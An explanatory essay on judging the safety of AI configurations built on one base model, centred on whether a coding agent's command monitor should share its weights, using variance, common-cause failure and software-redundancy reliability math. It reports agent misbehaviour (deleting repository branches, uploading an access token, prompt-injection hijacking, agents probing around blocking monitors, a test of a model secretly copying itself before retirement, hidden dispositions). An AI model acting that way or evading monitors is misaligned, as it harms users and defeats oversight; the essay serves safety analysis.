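# Comparing AI configurations built on the same base model: when shared uncertainty cancels and when it does not

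## Configurations of one model and what they share

A company that deploys a large language model usually combines it with other software, decides who may use the result and for what, and adds protections against harm. The same trained model can therefore be deployed in many configurations, and somebody has to judge which is safer, usually while knowing little about the model itself.

Suppose a company has a coding agent ready for release, a language model that reads a customer's files, writes code and runs commands on the customer's computer. The company wants an automatic monitor to check commands before they run, and it has two options. In the same-model option, the monitor runs on the same model as the agent and reads code well. In the outside-monitor option, the monitor runs on a weaker model from a different developer and reads code less well. The rest of the product is the same in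 both.

Nobody at the company knows how often the agent will attempt something harmful. The true rate could be once in a thousand sessions or once in a million. The company can sometimes rank the two options anyway, because the same agent does the work in both, so its rate of harmful attempts is the same and only the monitors need comparing. But that comparison has to reflect how well each monitor catches the harmful commands this agent tends to issue. A monitor that runs on the agent's own model may do well on harmful commands in general and badly on those.

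Companies already ship products close to this example. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, gathered from the documentation that the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the launch in March 2026. According to the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users could run the agent itself on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. Some agents therefore seem to have had a monitor on their own model, while others had one on a different model from the same developer. Product descriptions can make it hard to tell which arrangement is in use. Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* calls the classifier "a second model", and OpenAI describes the reviewer in its coding product, Codex, as a separate Codex agent. These descriptions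 indicate that the reviewer runs as a separate call with its own instructions, but not whether it runs on a different underlying model.

### The parts of a configuration

The *base model* is the trained model with its weights fixed. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they largely determine the model's output for a given input. In the example, the base model is the model that writes the code, after all its training, including any training to refuse harmful requests. (Some papers use "base model" only for a model before fine-tuning, the later training that adapts it to a task or makes it more useful.) A *configuration* is a base model together with its scaffold, access level, monitors and other safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system in nearly the same way, as one or more models combined with other components.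 "Configuration" also implies that the same model could be combined with different components.

The *scaffold*, or harness, is the software that connects the model to the customer's computer. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes the scaffold as turning incoming information into a form the model can process, then parsing the model's text and executing the commands in it. Without a scaffold, the coding model could write a command that deletes a database, but nothing would execute it.

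*Access level* covers who may use a configuration and which functions they can use. The company could sell the agent to everyone but reserve network access for customers it has vetted. A *safeguard* is anything the company adds to prevent or limit harm, such as refusal training, a classifier that screens requests, or a sandbox that keeps the agent away from the network or from files outside the project. Refusal training is part of the model's weights, so both options inherit it, including its gaps. The company can change a sandbox without changing the weights.

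A *monitor* is a safeguard that reads a model's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks some of them. Its designers choose what it reads. For example, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the auto mode classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's commentary or tool results. Two monitors with identical weights may well make different mistakes if one reads more than the other.

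Most of what the company does not know about its agent concerns its propensities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe a *capability* as roughly what a model would usually succeed at if it tried; a *propensity* is a behavioural tendency. Any competent coding agent can wipe a production database, but it is harder to measure how often it does so when it has the chance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) complains that indicators of propensity are mostly plain averages of some tendency, without the kind of formal model that exists for capabilities. A developer also cannot infer propensities from its own training plan, since unsafe ones can emerge without being taught, as the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk report on one model, points out.

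The harmful actions are often mundane. Anthropic's internal log of them includes an agent deleting remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and one uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do such things: it may overreach in trying to help, misjudge how far the effects of a command extend, be hijacked by instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page (prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not then see the last of these in practice. The company's single unknown number is therefore a sum of several, and not all of them are properties of the base model, because the rate of hijackings depends partly on who is attacking, and attackers can adapt to the monitor they face.

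A *hidden disposition* is a tendency that shows only under some conditions and that testing has not detected. For example, the coding agent might respect every boundary in the company's trials but, hours into a long session, find an exposed password and use it. The trials did not reveal this behaviour because none lasted that long. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

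### What the two options have in common

| | Same-model option | Outside-monitor option |
|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the code | The company's model | The same |
| Data behind that model | The company's | The same |
| Scaffold, sandbox, access level | As designed | The same |
| Test results on the agent | One set | The same set |
| Expert guesses about the agent | One set | The same set |
| Weights of the monitor | The agent's own | Another developer's |
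| Data behind the monitor | The agent's own | Different, probably with overlap |
| Skill at reading code | Higher | Lower |

Real configurations sometimes differ in only one respect. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a Codex setting in which a reviewer agent replaces the person who reviews the main agent's requests to go beyond its sandbox limits. The sandbox, approval policy, and network and file limits stay the same. More often, a new version of a product changes several things at once, and then nobody can tell which change made it safer.

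The rows on evidence deserve some suspicion. Many safety tests describe a situation to the bare model in a few sentences and ask what it would do. In one test discussed by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, the model learns that its company will retire its weights tomorrow, that it can secretly copy itself, and that it must choose what to do. An agent actually in that position would receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office gossip and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade, and would have to work out for itself that it faced this choice. They argue that inputs, possible actions, interaction with the environment and internal processing all differ so much that the bare model's answers are unlikely to represent the agent's behaviour. They call their case preliminary and the question an open empirical one.

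Errors in the tests may have little effect on the company's choice. Both options use the same scaffold, so tests that understate how often the agent attempts harm understate it for both. Likewise, if the tests provide no estimate and the company's engineers guess a number that is a hundred times too low, it is a hundred times too low for both. A company choosing between two *scaffolds* could not rely on this, because the tests might be nearly right about one and badly wrong about the other.

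### Shared ignorance and joint failure

People say that two risks are "dependent" and mean one of two quite different things.

The first is *shared ignorance*, in which a single unknown number enters both risk estimates. Someone who weighs two parcels on a scale with an unknown zero error doesn't learn what either weighs, but does learn which is heavier. Similarly, the company may not know within a factor of a thousand how much harm either option will let through, and still have good grounds for preferring one. The comparison can be more reliable than either estimate, but only under certain conditions. If the scale read low for large parcels and high for small ones, it could rank them wrongly.

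Nuclear safety analysts face the same issue when several of their estimates rest on the same knowledge. EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, calls this "state-of-knowledge correlation" and notes that NUREG-1855, a guide from the US nuclear regulator (the NRC), calls it epistemic correlation. NUREG-1855 divides uncertainty from lack of knowledge into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty, and this division is also useful for the coding agent. The rate of harmful attempts is an unmeasured parameter. Whether one rate can describe both short and long sessions is a question about the risk model. A hidden disposition falls under completeness because the analysis left it out. The quick argument for ranking the two monitors deals only with the unmeasured parameter.

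*Joint failure*, the other sense of "dependent", means that one event or one standing flaw defeats several safeguards. Engineers call this common-cause failure. IADC's *Common-Cause Failure*, an entry in a drilling industry lexicon, collects the standard definitions, under which different items fail from the same direct cause, within a relatively short time, and without one failure causing another, which excludes cascading failures.

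In the same-model option, the agent could mistake a colleague's branch for its own and issue a command to delete it. The monitor could then make the same mistake when it reads the command, because it has the same weights and much the same information, not because the agent passed the mistake on.

A developer can remove some causes of such a failure without changing the monitor's weights. Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier because hostile text enters through them, and withholds the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. OpenAI argues for separating the roles because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. These are good reasons to expect a model to judge better as a reviewer than it did as an agent,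 but these measures do not correct a misjudgement that comes from the weights and persists when the role changes.

A configuration can be worse than its parts suggest when those parts fail together. The NRC told reactor operators that joint failure can be a major cause of failure in highly redundant systems, and gave the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as one example. According to the standard quoted in IADC's *Dependent Failures*, leaving dependence out of the calculation makes the estimated risk too low. The estimate is then no longer conservative, which the standard considers unacceptable in a safety study.

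Stacking safeguards is usually called defence in depth, which Bengio and colleagues define as multiple layers of *independent* safeguards. The definition assumes independence, but adding a second layer does not make it independent of the first. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on systems that learn to predict their surroundings, is more explicit about what independence would require. It says safeguards should rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component does not defeat every layer. By that standard, the outside monitor is a partial improvement because it uses a different model. But if it reads the same transcript as the other monitor would, it adds no new observations, and neither monitor can see anything the transcript omits.

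The two senses differ in what happens if the company learns the agent's exact rate of harmful attempts. The shared uncertainty about that rate disappears, so both risk estimates become more precise. The monitor still allows the same deletions as before, because measurement can reveal a joint failure but only a change to the configuration can remove it.

Both are present in the opening example, and both result from reusing one set of weights. The same weights do the coding in both options, so the unknown rate may drop out of the comparison. In one option they also do the monitoring, so that option may have a gap in monitoring where the company most needs it. If the agent has a hidden disposition, a monitor built on the same model may be the least able to detect it, and the ranking could then depend on what the company hoped to ignore.

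### Which is safer, by what factor, and by how much

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the same-model monitor misses one harmful command in ten and the outside monitor misses two in ten, however often the agent misbehaves. The company can then conclude that the same-model monitor is the safer option and that the outside monitor would let through twice as many harmful commands.

The comparison shows which option is safer, but not by how much. If the agent attempts ten harmful commands a year, the same-model monitor spares customers one of them. If the agent attempts ten thousand, it spares them a thousand. This matters when the safer option is more expensive or slows the product, because whether it is worthwhile depends on how many harmful commands it spares customers, and nobody knows how many the agent will attempt. If the shares stop holding because the same-model monitor's misses are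 concentrated on exactly what this agent does wrong, it is also unclear which option is safer.

The company can't tell from any of the three answers whether to release anything, because the safer of two options may still be unacceptable. Bengio and colleagues distinguish marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing technology already poses, from a risk threshold, which is a limit that separates acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Shared uncertainty may cancel when the company compares two configurations, but all of it remains when the company compares either one with a fixed limit.

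How a configuration is judged also depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic says that, given the share of dangerous actions its classifier misses, auto mode is a substantial improvement for a user who had switched off all permission checks but arguably a step back for one who had been reading every request carefully. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its subscribers, based on a comparison with how users typically review requests. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), still advises them to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

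## When uncertainty about the shared model cancels

Two configurations of the same model share its unknown rate of harmful attempts, but that rate cancels out of a comparison only if their risks depend on it in a particular way. The condition is different for a ranking, a ratio and a difference.

### The variance of a difference

Let A and B stand for the risks of two configurations, in harmful events per million tasks. Whoever compares them is unsure of both numbers. Variance measures how widely the plausible values of a number spread around their average, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if high values of A tend to go with high values of B. For the difference between the two risks,

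Var(A − B) = Var A + Var B − 2 Cov(A, B).

A shared unknown affects the comparison through the last term, the covariance. Suppose both risks have a variance of 1, so that the covariance equals the correlation. If the risks are uncorrelated, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41, compared with 1 for either risk alone. At a correlation of 0.9 it falls to 0.45, and at −0.5 it rises to 1.73. Building both configurations on one model therefore makes the comparison more precise if it causes the two risks to rise and fall together, and less precise if it causes them to move in opposite directions.

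Even with a correlation of exactly 1, the difference can be uncertain, because its standard deviation equals the gap between the two standard deviations. If A has a standard deviation of 5 and B has a standard deviation of 2, the difference has a standard deviation of 3.

### A rate that multiplies both risks

Suppose a model makes 1, 10 or 100 harmful attempts per million tasks, and the company considers the three rates equally likely. Configuration A's monitor lets 50% of the attempts through, and configuration B's lets 20% through.

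| Attempts per million tasks | A lets through | B lets through | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | 30 |

B is safer in every row, always by a factor of 2.5, so the unknown rate cancels out of the ranking and the ratio. The absolute difference varies a hundredfold, as the rate does.

Someone who saw only the two ranges would probably miss this, because they overlap almost completely. A's risk runs from 0.5 to 50 per million and B's from 0.2 to 20. An analyst who treated the risks as unrelated would pair each of A's three values with each of B's and find A safer in three of the nine combinations. None of those three can occur, because each requires the same model to have two different rates. Drawing the rate separately for each configuration in a computer simulation introduces the same error. This error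 changes the calculated probability that B is safer, but not the average difference, which is 11.1 per million with either method.

If B is worth its extra price only when it stops at least five more harmful events per million tasks than A, then it is worth buying only if the highest rate, shown in the last row, is the true one. That rate also accounts for 90% of the average difference, so the case for B depends mostly on how likely the company thinks that rate is.

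All of this assumes that each monitor lets through the same share of attempts at every rate.

### An unknown that adds to both risks

Some harm bypasses the monitor. For example, the coding agent gives advice in conversation, and a monitor that reads commands cannot intervene when customers carry out that advice by hand. Suppose bad advice causes an unknown number of harmful events, U, and each configuration adds a known number of its own, 3 for A and 1 for B. Then A's risk is U + 3 and B's is U + 1.

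A causes two more harmful events per million tasks than B, whatever U is. But the ratio of their rates is 2 if U is 1, about 1.2 if U is 10, and about 1.02 if U is 100. Nobody has measured U, so the claim that A is twice as dangerous as B could be correct or badly misleading.

*Methods in causal inference. Part 2* has a similar example in which two groups of people receive a treatment. The treatment raises the average outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in the other. Both averages rise by 5, but the first doubles and the second increases by a third.

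When two configurations differ in risk, an unknown property of the shared model that affects those risks cannot cancel from both their ratio and their difference. If A's risk is always 2.5 times B's, the difference between them grows whenever B's risk rises. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) explains that, in general, when a treatment and another variable both cause an outcome, the treatment's effect will vary with the other variable on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. Here the treatment is the choice of configuration, and the other variable is the unknown property of the model.

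Whether an effect appears to differ between groups can depend heavily on the scale used to measure it. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne, 2005) discusses a British trial of ultrasound scans for infants with suspected hip problems. One outcome was whether the infant later had any hip treatment. Scanning was associated with a fall in the treatment rate from 97% to 68% among infants under strong suspicion, and from 32% to 28% among those under moderate suspicion. A statistical test gave no clear evidence that the effect differed between the groups on the ratio scale (P = 0.14), but strong evidence that it did on the difference scale (P < 0.001).

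White and Elbourne advise investigators to choose in advance the scale on which the effect is most likely to be constant. In their example, a vaccination campaign halves the unvaccinated share of one group from 20% to 10%. In another group, 80% are unvaccinated. If that group has never had a campaign before, a halving to 40% is a reasonable guess, but if its members distrust vaccination, the share may fall only to about 64%.

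The same reasoning applies to a monitor. A model with a high rate of harmful attempts may make more ordinary mistakes, such as deleting the wrong directory, and the monitor might then catch the usual share of them. But the rate could also be high because the model tries a different route each time the monitor blocks it, in which case the monitor would probably let a larger share through. The company needs some view about which is happening before it can claim that the rate cancels.

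### Unequal responses

A more general form covers cases between and beyond these two:

log risk = a × unknown + own error.

Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences. Let the unknown be the logarithm of the model's rate of harmful attempts, and let *a* be how strongly the configuration's risk responds to it. A tenfold rise in the rate raises the risk tenfold when *a* is 1 and has no effect when *a* is 0. The "own error" covers everything specific to one configuration, including the share of attempts its monitor lets through and any uncertainty about that share.

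Subtracting B's equation from A's gives

log A − log B = (a_A − a_B) × unknown + (own error of A − own error of B).

If each configuration's own errors are unrelated to the unknown, the unknown adds (a_A − a_B)² × Var(unknown) to the variance of this difference. Unless somebody measures the unknown exactly, this term is zero only when both configurations respond equally to the unknown (a_A = a_B). In the example with 50% and 20%, both responses are 1, so the term is zero.

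A small departure from equal response can undermine the comparison more than the formula suggests. Suppose A still lets through 50% of attempts at every rate. B still lets through 20% when the model makes one attempt per million tasks, but its response is now 1.25, so the share it lets through grows with the rate.

| Attempts per million tasks | A lets through | B lets through | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
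| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | B |
| 10 | 5 | 3.6 | B |
| 100 | 50 | 63 | A |

The ranking reverses at about 39 attempts per million, even though the shared uncertainty has almost gone by two measures. The responses differ by 0.25, so the shared part of the variance is only a sixteenth of the variance of the unknown, and the two log risks still have a correlation of exactly 1. But the unknown spans a factor of a hundred, and over that range a slight difference in response is enough to eliminate B's initial advantage.

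Opposite responses are worse. If one configuration has a response of 1 and the other of −1, the shared part is four times the variance of the unknown. This could happen when the unknown is a capability. Suppose the coding model understands code better than the company thinks. A monitor built on that model might catch more than expected, while a weaker monitor from another developer might catch less, because the agent's harmful commands would be harder to recognise. The risk would then be lower than expected with the first monitor and higher with the second.

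The errors specific to each configuration remain in every case. Suppose the company got its figures of 50% and 20% by showing each monitor 50 harmful commands, of which A's missed 25 and B's missed 10. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.3 to 4.6 by the usual approximation. Testing the monitors on more commands would narrow that interval, but learning the agent's true rate of harmful attempts would not.

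### What a ranking requires

To rank two configurations, we only need to know that one is safer at every plausible value of the unknown. If A always lets through 50% of attempts, while B lets through 20% when attempts are rare and 45% when they are common, then B is safer throughout, even though neither the ratio nor the difference between them is constant.

The company can also check this condition without assigning probabilities to the rates 1, 10 and 100. It has to say which values are plausible, including for the monitors' performance. B's monitor at its plausible worst must still let through less than A's at its plausible best. Most of the argument then depends on which values the company counts as plausible. If it leaves out a high rate because it has never seen one, it has assumed part of its conclusion.

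If the ranking reverses at some rate, then to rank the configurations the company only needs to know whether the model's true rate is above or below that crossing point, which is usually much easier to find out than the rate itself. In the table above, the crossing point is about 39 attempts per million. Evidence that the true rate is below 20 would settle the ranking in B's favour, even if it didn't narrow the rate any further.

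If it can't find out which rate is correct, it has to weigh all three, and "safer" becomes ambiguous. If the rates are equally likely, B has a two-in-three chance of being safer. But A lets through fewer harmful events on average, 18.5 per million compared with 22.3 for B, because the highest rate dominates the average.

White and Elbourne describe the same distinction in medicine. In a quantitative interaction, a treatment helps every group, but some more than others. In a qualitative interaction, it helps one group but is useless or harmful in another. Changing the measure can usually remove a quantitative interaction, as switching from differences to ratios does in the first table, but it cannot remove a qualitative one.

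In a large-scale example from genetics, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, tested whether scores that predict a person's traits from their genes have different effects in men and women. The effect on height clearly differed when height was measured in centimetres, but the evidence for a difference disappeared on a logarithmic scale. This suggests that the genetic effects multiply height, so they are larger in centimetres for men, who are taller on average. Across 32 traits, taking logarithms removed 23% of the significant interactions with sex, and a wider family of transformations removed 46%. But if a gene raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another, no change of scale that preserves the order of the values removes the reversal.

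If the ratio between two configurations' results changes with the unknown, this may mean only that the comparison would be simpler on another scale. Changing the scale doesn't help if the unknown affects which configuration ranks higher.

### Common random numbers

Engineers who compare designs by simulation use a technique called common random numbers to cause cancellation on purpose. To compare two ways of running a queue, they simulate both with the same random arrivals and service times, so that neither gets easier inputs. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, start from the variance formula above and ask when sharing the inputs makes the covariance positive.

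Glasserman and Yao's answer depends on monotonicity and continuity. The two systems should respond in the same direction when an input changes, and their outputs should be close when their inputs are close. If longer service times lengthen the wait in both queues, a run with unusually slow service increases both waits, and most of that increase cancels when the engineer subtracts one wait from the other. If an input raised one output and lowered the other, subtracting would add the two effects. Glasserman and Yao note that similar reasoning applies to ratios of averages.

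Heidelberger and Iglehart (1978), in *Comparing Stochastic Systems Using Regenerative Simulation with Common Random Numbers*, had earlier proved for one class of random processes that the covariance cannot be negative when both performance measures rise with the state of the system, and that it is negative when one rises and the other falls. They also calculated that common random numbers reduced the variance of the difference by roughly 80% to 97% for queues with limited capacity and for repair shops that maintain a set of machines.

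Simulating two stock-keeping policies with the same customers reduced the variance by only 3% or 4%, which surprised the researchers because the comparison had seemed an ideal use of the method. They attributed the poor result to the reorder point, the stock level below which each policy orders enough to fill the shelves. If one shop is just above its reorder point and the other is well above, the next sale can trigger a delivery that raises the first shop's stock, while the second shop's stock falls by one item. Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, report a worse result for a typical inventory model. Sharing the inputs made the results negatively correlated, which raised the variance above that of two independent simulations.

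Giving the two policies identical demand didn't help in these experiments, because they reacted to it differently. A shared base model is likewise an input, and two configurations can react to it differently. Many safeguards also have a threshold similar to a reorder point. A monitor may block a command only when its suspicion score passes a limit, or the scaffold may end a session after three blocked commands. A small change in the agent's behaviour can then change the outcome greatly under one configuration and hardly at all under the other.

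The technique also works on language models, within the same limits. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to probabilities it calculates. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) had different models make these picks with the same random numbers. Sharing the random numbers reduced the samples needed for the same precision by 40% when comparing two small models from Meta's Llama family on computer science questions. The reduction reached 75% for sufficiently similar models, but there was no reduction for very different models, where the correlation was practically zero.

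Corvelo Benz and colleagues also found that sharing randomness between models can change the win rates themselves, meaning how often one model's response beats another's, even though it leaves the average difference in scores unchanged. In a constructed example with three models, the one that ranked last under independent randomness ranked first under shared randomness. Similarly, for the two monitors in the first table, the pairing changes how often B comes out ahead but not the average gap.

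Sharing the test questions is a simpler way to get a positive covariance. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) considers two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. The gap between them must be 11 percentage points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores the shared questions, but 8 points if it compares the models question by question. Also averaging over repeated answers lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. On many benchmarks, Wang finds that the variance of the paired difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score. If the two models' variances are equal, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, well below the 0.9 that would make the difference precise. The gain depends on the correlation being positive, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*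 (2026) also shows.

The company should therefore test both monitors on the same harmful commands. If the monitors tend to miss the same commands, this makes the comparison more precise without extra testing. The test commands still have to resemble the ones this agent tends to issue.

### Access levels and capability thresholds

The company also has to decide whether to offer network access to every customer or only to those it has vetted. Open access includes all the vetted customers and adds others. If the additional customers can add harm but cannot reduce it, open access is never safer than vetted access, so the company can rank the two options on safety without knowing what the model is capable of.

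The assumption can fail if customers who are turned away use a less safe product instead, or if they would have used the agent to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Where the assumption holds, the company can know which access level is safer without testing the model.

Whether the restriction is worth its cost is a separate question. Suppose the danger is that a customer uses the agent to break into other people's servers, and that attempts succeed only above a certain level of skill. Suppose also, with invented figures, that open access would bring in ten customers a year who would try, each success would do $1 million of damage, and vetting would keep all ten out but cost $2 million in lost business.

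The restriction costs $2 million. It prevents $10 million of damage if the model is above the threshold and none if the model is below it, so on average it pays for itself if the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds 20%. At even odds, it prevents an average of $5 million of damage, with an equally large standard deviation.

Both access levels use the same model, but none of this uncertainty cancels, because only one of them responds to it. With open access, damage from break-ins jumps from zero to $10 million at the threshold, while with vetted access it stays at zero. The equal-response condition fails here about as badly as it can without the responses having opposite signs. As with the reorder point, a small change in the input causes a sudden change in one system and none in the other.

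The uncertainty does cancel when the company compares two imperfect forms of vetting. If one lets through five of the ten would-be attackers and the other lets through two, then the stricter form is safer by a factor of 2.5 above the threshold, and the two are equally safe below it. The company can therefore know that the stricter form is at least as safe without knowing whether it needs vetting at all.

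A test of the model's skill is most useful here when it can clearly show whether the model is above or below the threshold. A precise score helps little if nobody knows what score a successful break-in requires. The required score depends partly on how well the targets are defended and partly on the scaffold, since the same weights may pass the threshold with better tools.

Cheap restrictions take much less evidence to justify. If vetting cost $100,000 instead of $2 million, it would pay for itself at any probability above 1%, and the company might reasonably require it before running any tests. The company could also restrict access at first and widen it after testing. It would lose some months of business by waiting, but damage done while access was open too early would be permanent.

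## How joint failure and hidden dispositions change a ranking

Many configurations put several safeguards in a row, so that a harmful action does damage only if all of them miss it. To rank such configurations, a company needs to know how often the safeguards miss the same action, which it cannot work out from their separate miss rates alone. Numbers in this section are illustrative unless a source is named.

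### Two layers and the hard cases

Suppose every command from the coding agent passes through two safeguards, and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful commands get past both (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

Now suppose that nine-tenths of the harmful commands are easy to recognise, such as one that wipes a disk, and each safeguard misses 5% of these. The remaining tenth are hard to recognise, such as a deletion spread over several innocent-looking scripts, and each safeguard misses 55% of them.

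| Harmful commands | Share of total | Each safeguard misses | Both miss | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.225% |
| Hard | 10% | 55% | 30.25% | 3.025% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 3.25% | 3.25% |

Each safeguard still misses 10% of cases overall, but both miss the same case 3.25% of the time, more than three times the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Nearly all of these joint misses come from the hard tenth of cases.

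Another configuration has two unrelated safeguards that each miss 15% of harmful commands, whether easy or hard, so together they let 2.25% through. An analyst who multiplied each pair's miss rates would compare 1% with 2.25% and choose the wrong pair.

In the table, the two safeguards fail independently of each other within each kind of command, easy or hard. Their failures become dependent because nobody knows in advance which kind will arrive. A random harmful command has a 10% chance of being hard. If the first safeguard misses it, that chance rises to 55%, and the chance that the second safeguard also misses it rises from 10% to 32.5%.

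The ranking therefore depends on how common hard commands are. The two pairs are equally safe when about 6.7% of harmful commands are hard, and the pair with the 10% miss rates is safer when the share is lower. But an attacker who finds out which commands are hard can send only those, and that pair then lets 30.25% of them through.

### The mean of a square

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived the general result in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers hoped to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee asked how often the versions would fail together if the teams worked independently.

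Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input x. Later authors call this the difficulty of x. Two independently written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The second equality only rearranges the definition of variance. (E[θ])² is the prediction under independence, and Var(θ) is how much that prediction falls short. In the table above, the mean miss rate is 0.10 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.0225, so E[θ²] = 0.01 + 0.0225 = 0.0325.

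A variance is never negative, so assuming independence here never overstates the risk of joint failure. It gives the right answer only if all inputs are equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that both have a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails together 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected under independence.

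Highly reliable programs can depart from independence even more. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and on almost 99% of inputs no program fails. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would reduce the failure probability by more than five orders of magnitude. Because the failures are concentrated on the remaining inputs, the vote reduces it by only about two. Reaching a failure probability below one in a billion takes seventeen programs instead of five. Eckhardt and Lee had to assume this distribution of failures because they had almost no data on real programs.

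*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a smaller example with five possible inputs and four programs. A single program fails with probability 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.0000336, but the correct figure is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. Adding the second program still lowers the probability of failure, but by much less than independence predicts.

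Two monitors with the same weights can be more alike than two independently written programs. If the model always gives the same verdict on the same command, each command has a miss probability of either 0 or 1. With a 10% miss rate, the variance of this probability across commands is 0.09, the highest possible at that rate, and the second monitor misses every command the first one misses. Different instructions, different information or random variation in the model's answers could reduce the overlap.

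The result also depends on how the company combines the verdicts. In the table, either safeguard can block a command alone. If three such safeguards decide by majority vote, they miss 6.4% of harmful commands. A very large panel would miss almost exactly 10%, because each member misses more than half of the hard commands, so the majority nearly always lets them through. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in some of their cases, where adding versions first reduced the failure probability and then raised it.

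### Safeguards with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs came from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the processes differ, for example in programming language or testing method. Inputs that are difficult for programs from process A may then be easy for programs from process B, so there are two difficulty functions:

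P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose one safeguard misses 55% of deletions hidden in scripts, another misses 55% of stolen passwords hidden in log files, and each kind makes up a tenth of harmful commands. Each safeguard misses 5% of everything else, and therefore 10% of harmful commands overall. If their misses are independent within each kind of command, both safeguards miss the same command 0.75% of the time, compared with 1% if their misses were independent overall.

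Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They report that data from one experiment with multiple program versions gave a positive correlation, and data from another gave a negative one, though they call the second case rather contrived. They conclude that the dependence must be measured. For AI monitors, that means testing how often they miss the same attacks. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends this kind of model beyond software.

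A different safeguard can also be too weak to be worth using. Suppose the company replaces one of the two safeguards in the table with an unrelated one that misses 40% of every kind of command. The pair then misses 4%, up from 3.25%. The replacement lowers the pair's miss rate only if it misses less than 32.5%, which is more than three times the miss rate of the safeguard it replaces.

These formulas describe averages over many possible programs, and a particular pair may do much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues discuss an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions clearly did not fail independently. Systems of three versions that needed two to be right were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, but some were considerably less reliable than some single versions. Likewise, the advice to use a monitor from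 another developer may be good in general but wrong for a particular product.

Improving both safeguards can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. If the company corrects both safeguards until neither misses any easy command, each safeguard's miss rate falls from 10% to 5.5%, but the share of commands that both miss falls only from 3.25% to 3.025%.

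### An unknown shared by two components

Littlewood and Miller also point out that input and program can swap roles in this model. The algebra stays the same if the uncertain quantity is the failure rate of an unknown program instead of the difficulty of an unknown input.

Nuclear analysts know this version as state-of-knowledge correlation. Suppose a safety system has two valves of the same type, and the analyst believes that both have the same probability *p* of failing on demand but is unsure of its value. If they fail independently once *p* is known, the average probability that both fail is

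E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p).

An analyst who squares the best estimate of *p* leaves out the variance. So does one who draws a separate value of *p* for each valve in a simulation. Apostolakis and Kaplan described this pitfall in 1981. The 2013 draft of NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, or NUREG-1855, asks analysts either to include the effect or to show that it is negligible. (A PRA is a probabilistic risk assessment.)

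This correlation matters more when analysts know less. The NRC expects parameter uncertainty to be greater for new reactor designs because some of their components have no operating history. A company that builds two safeguards on a newly trained model similarly has little operating history for that model.

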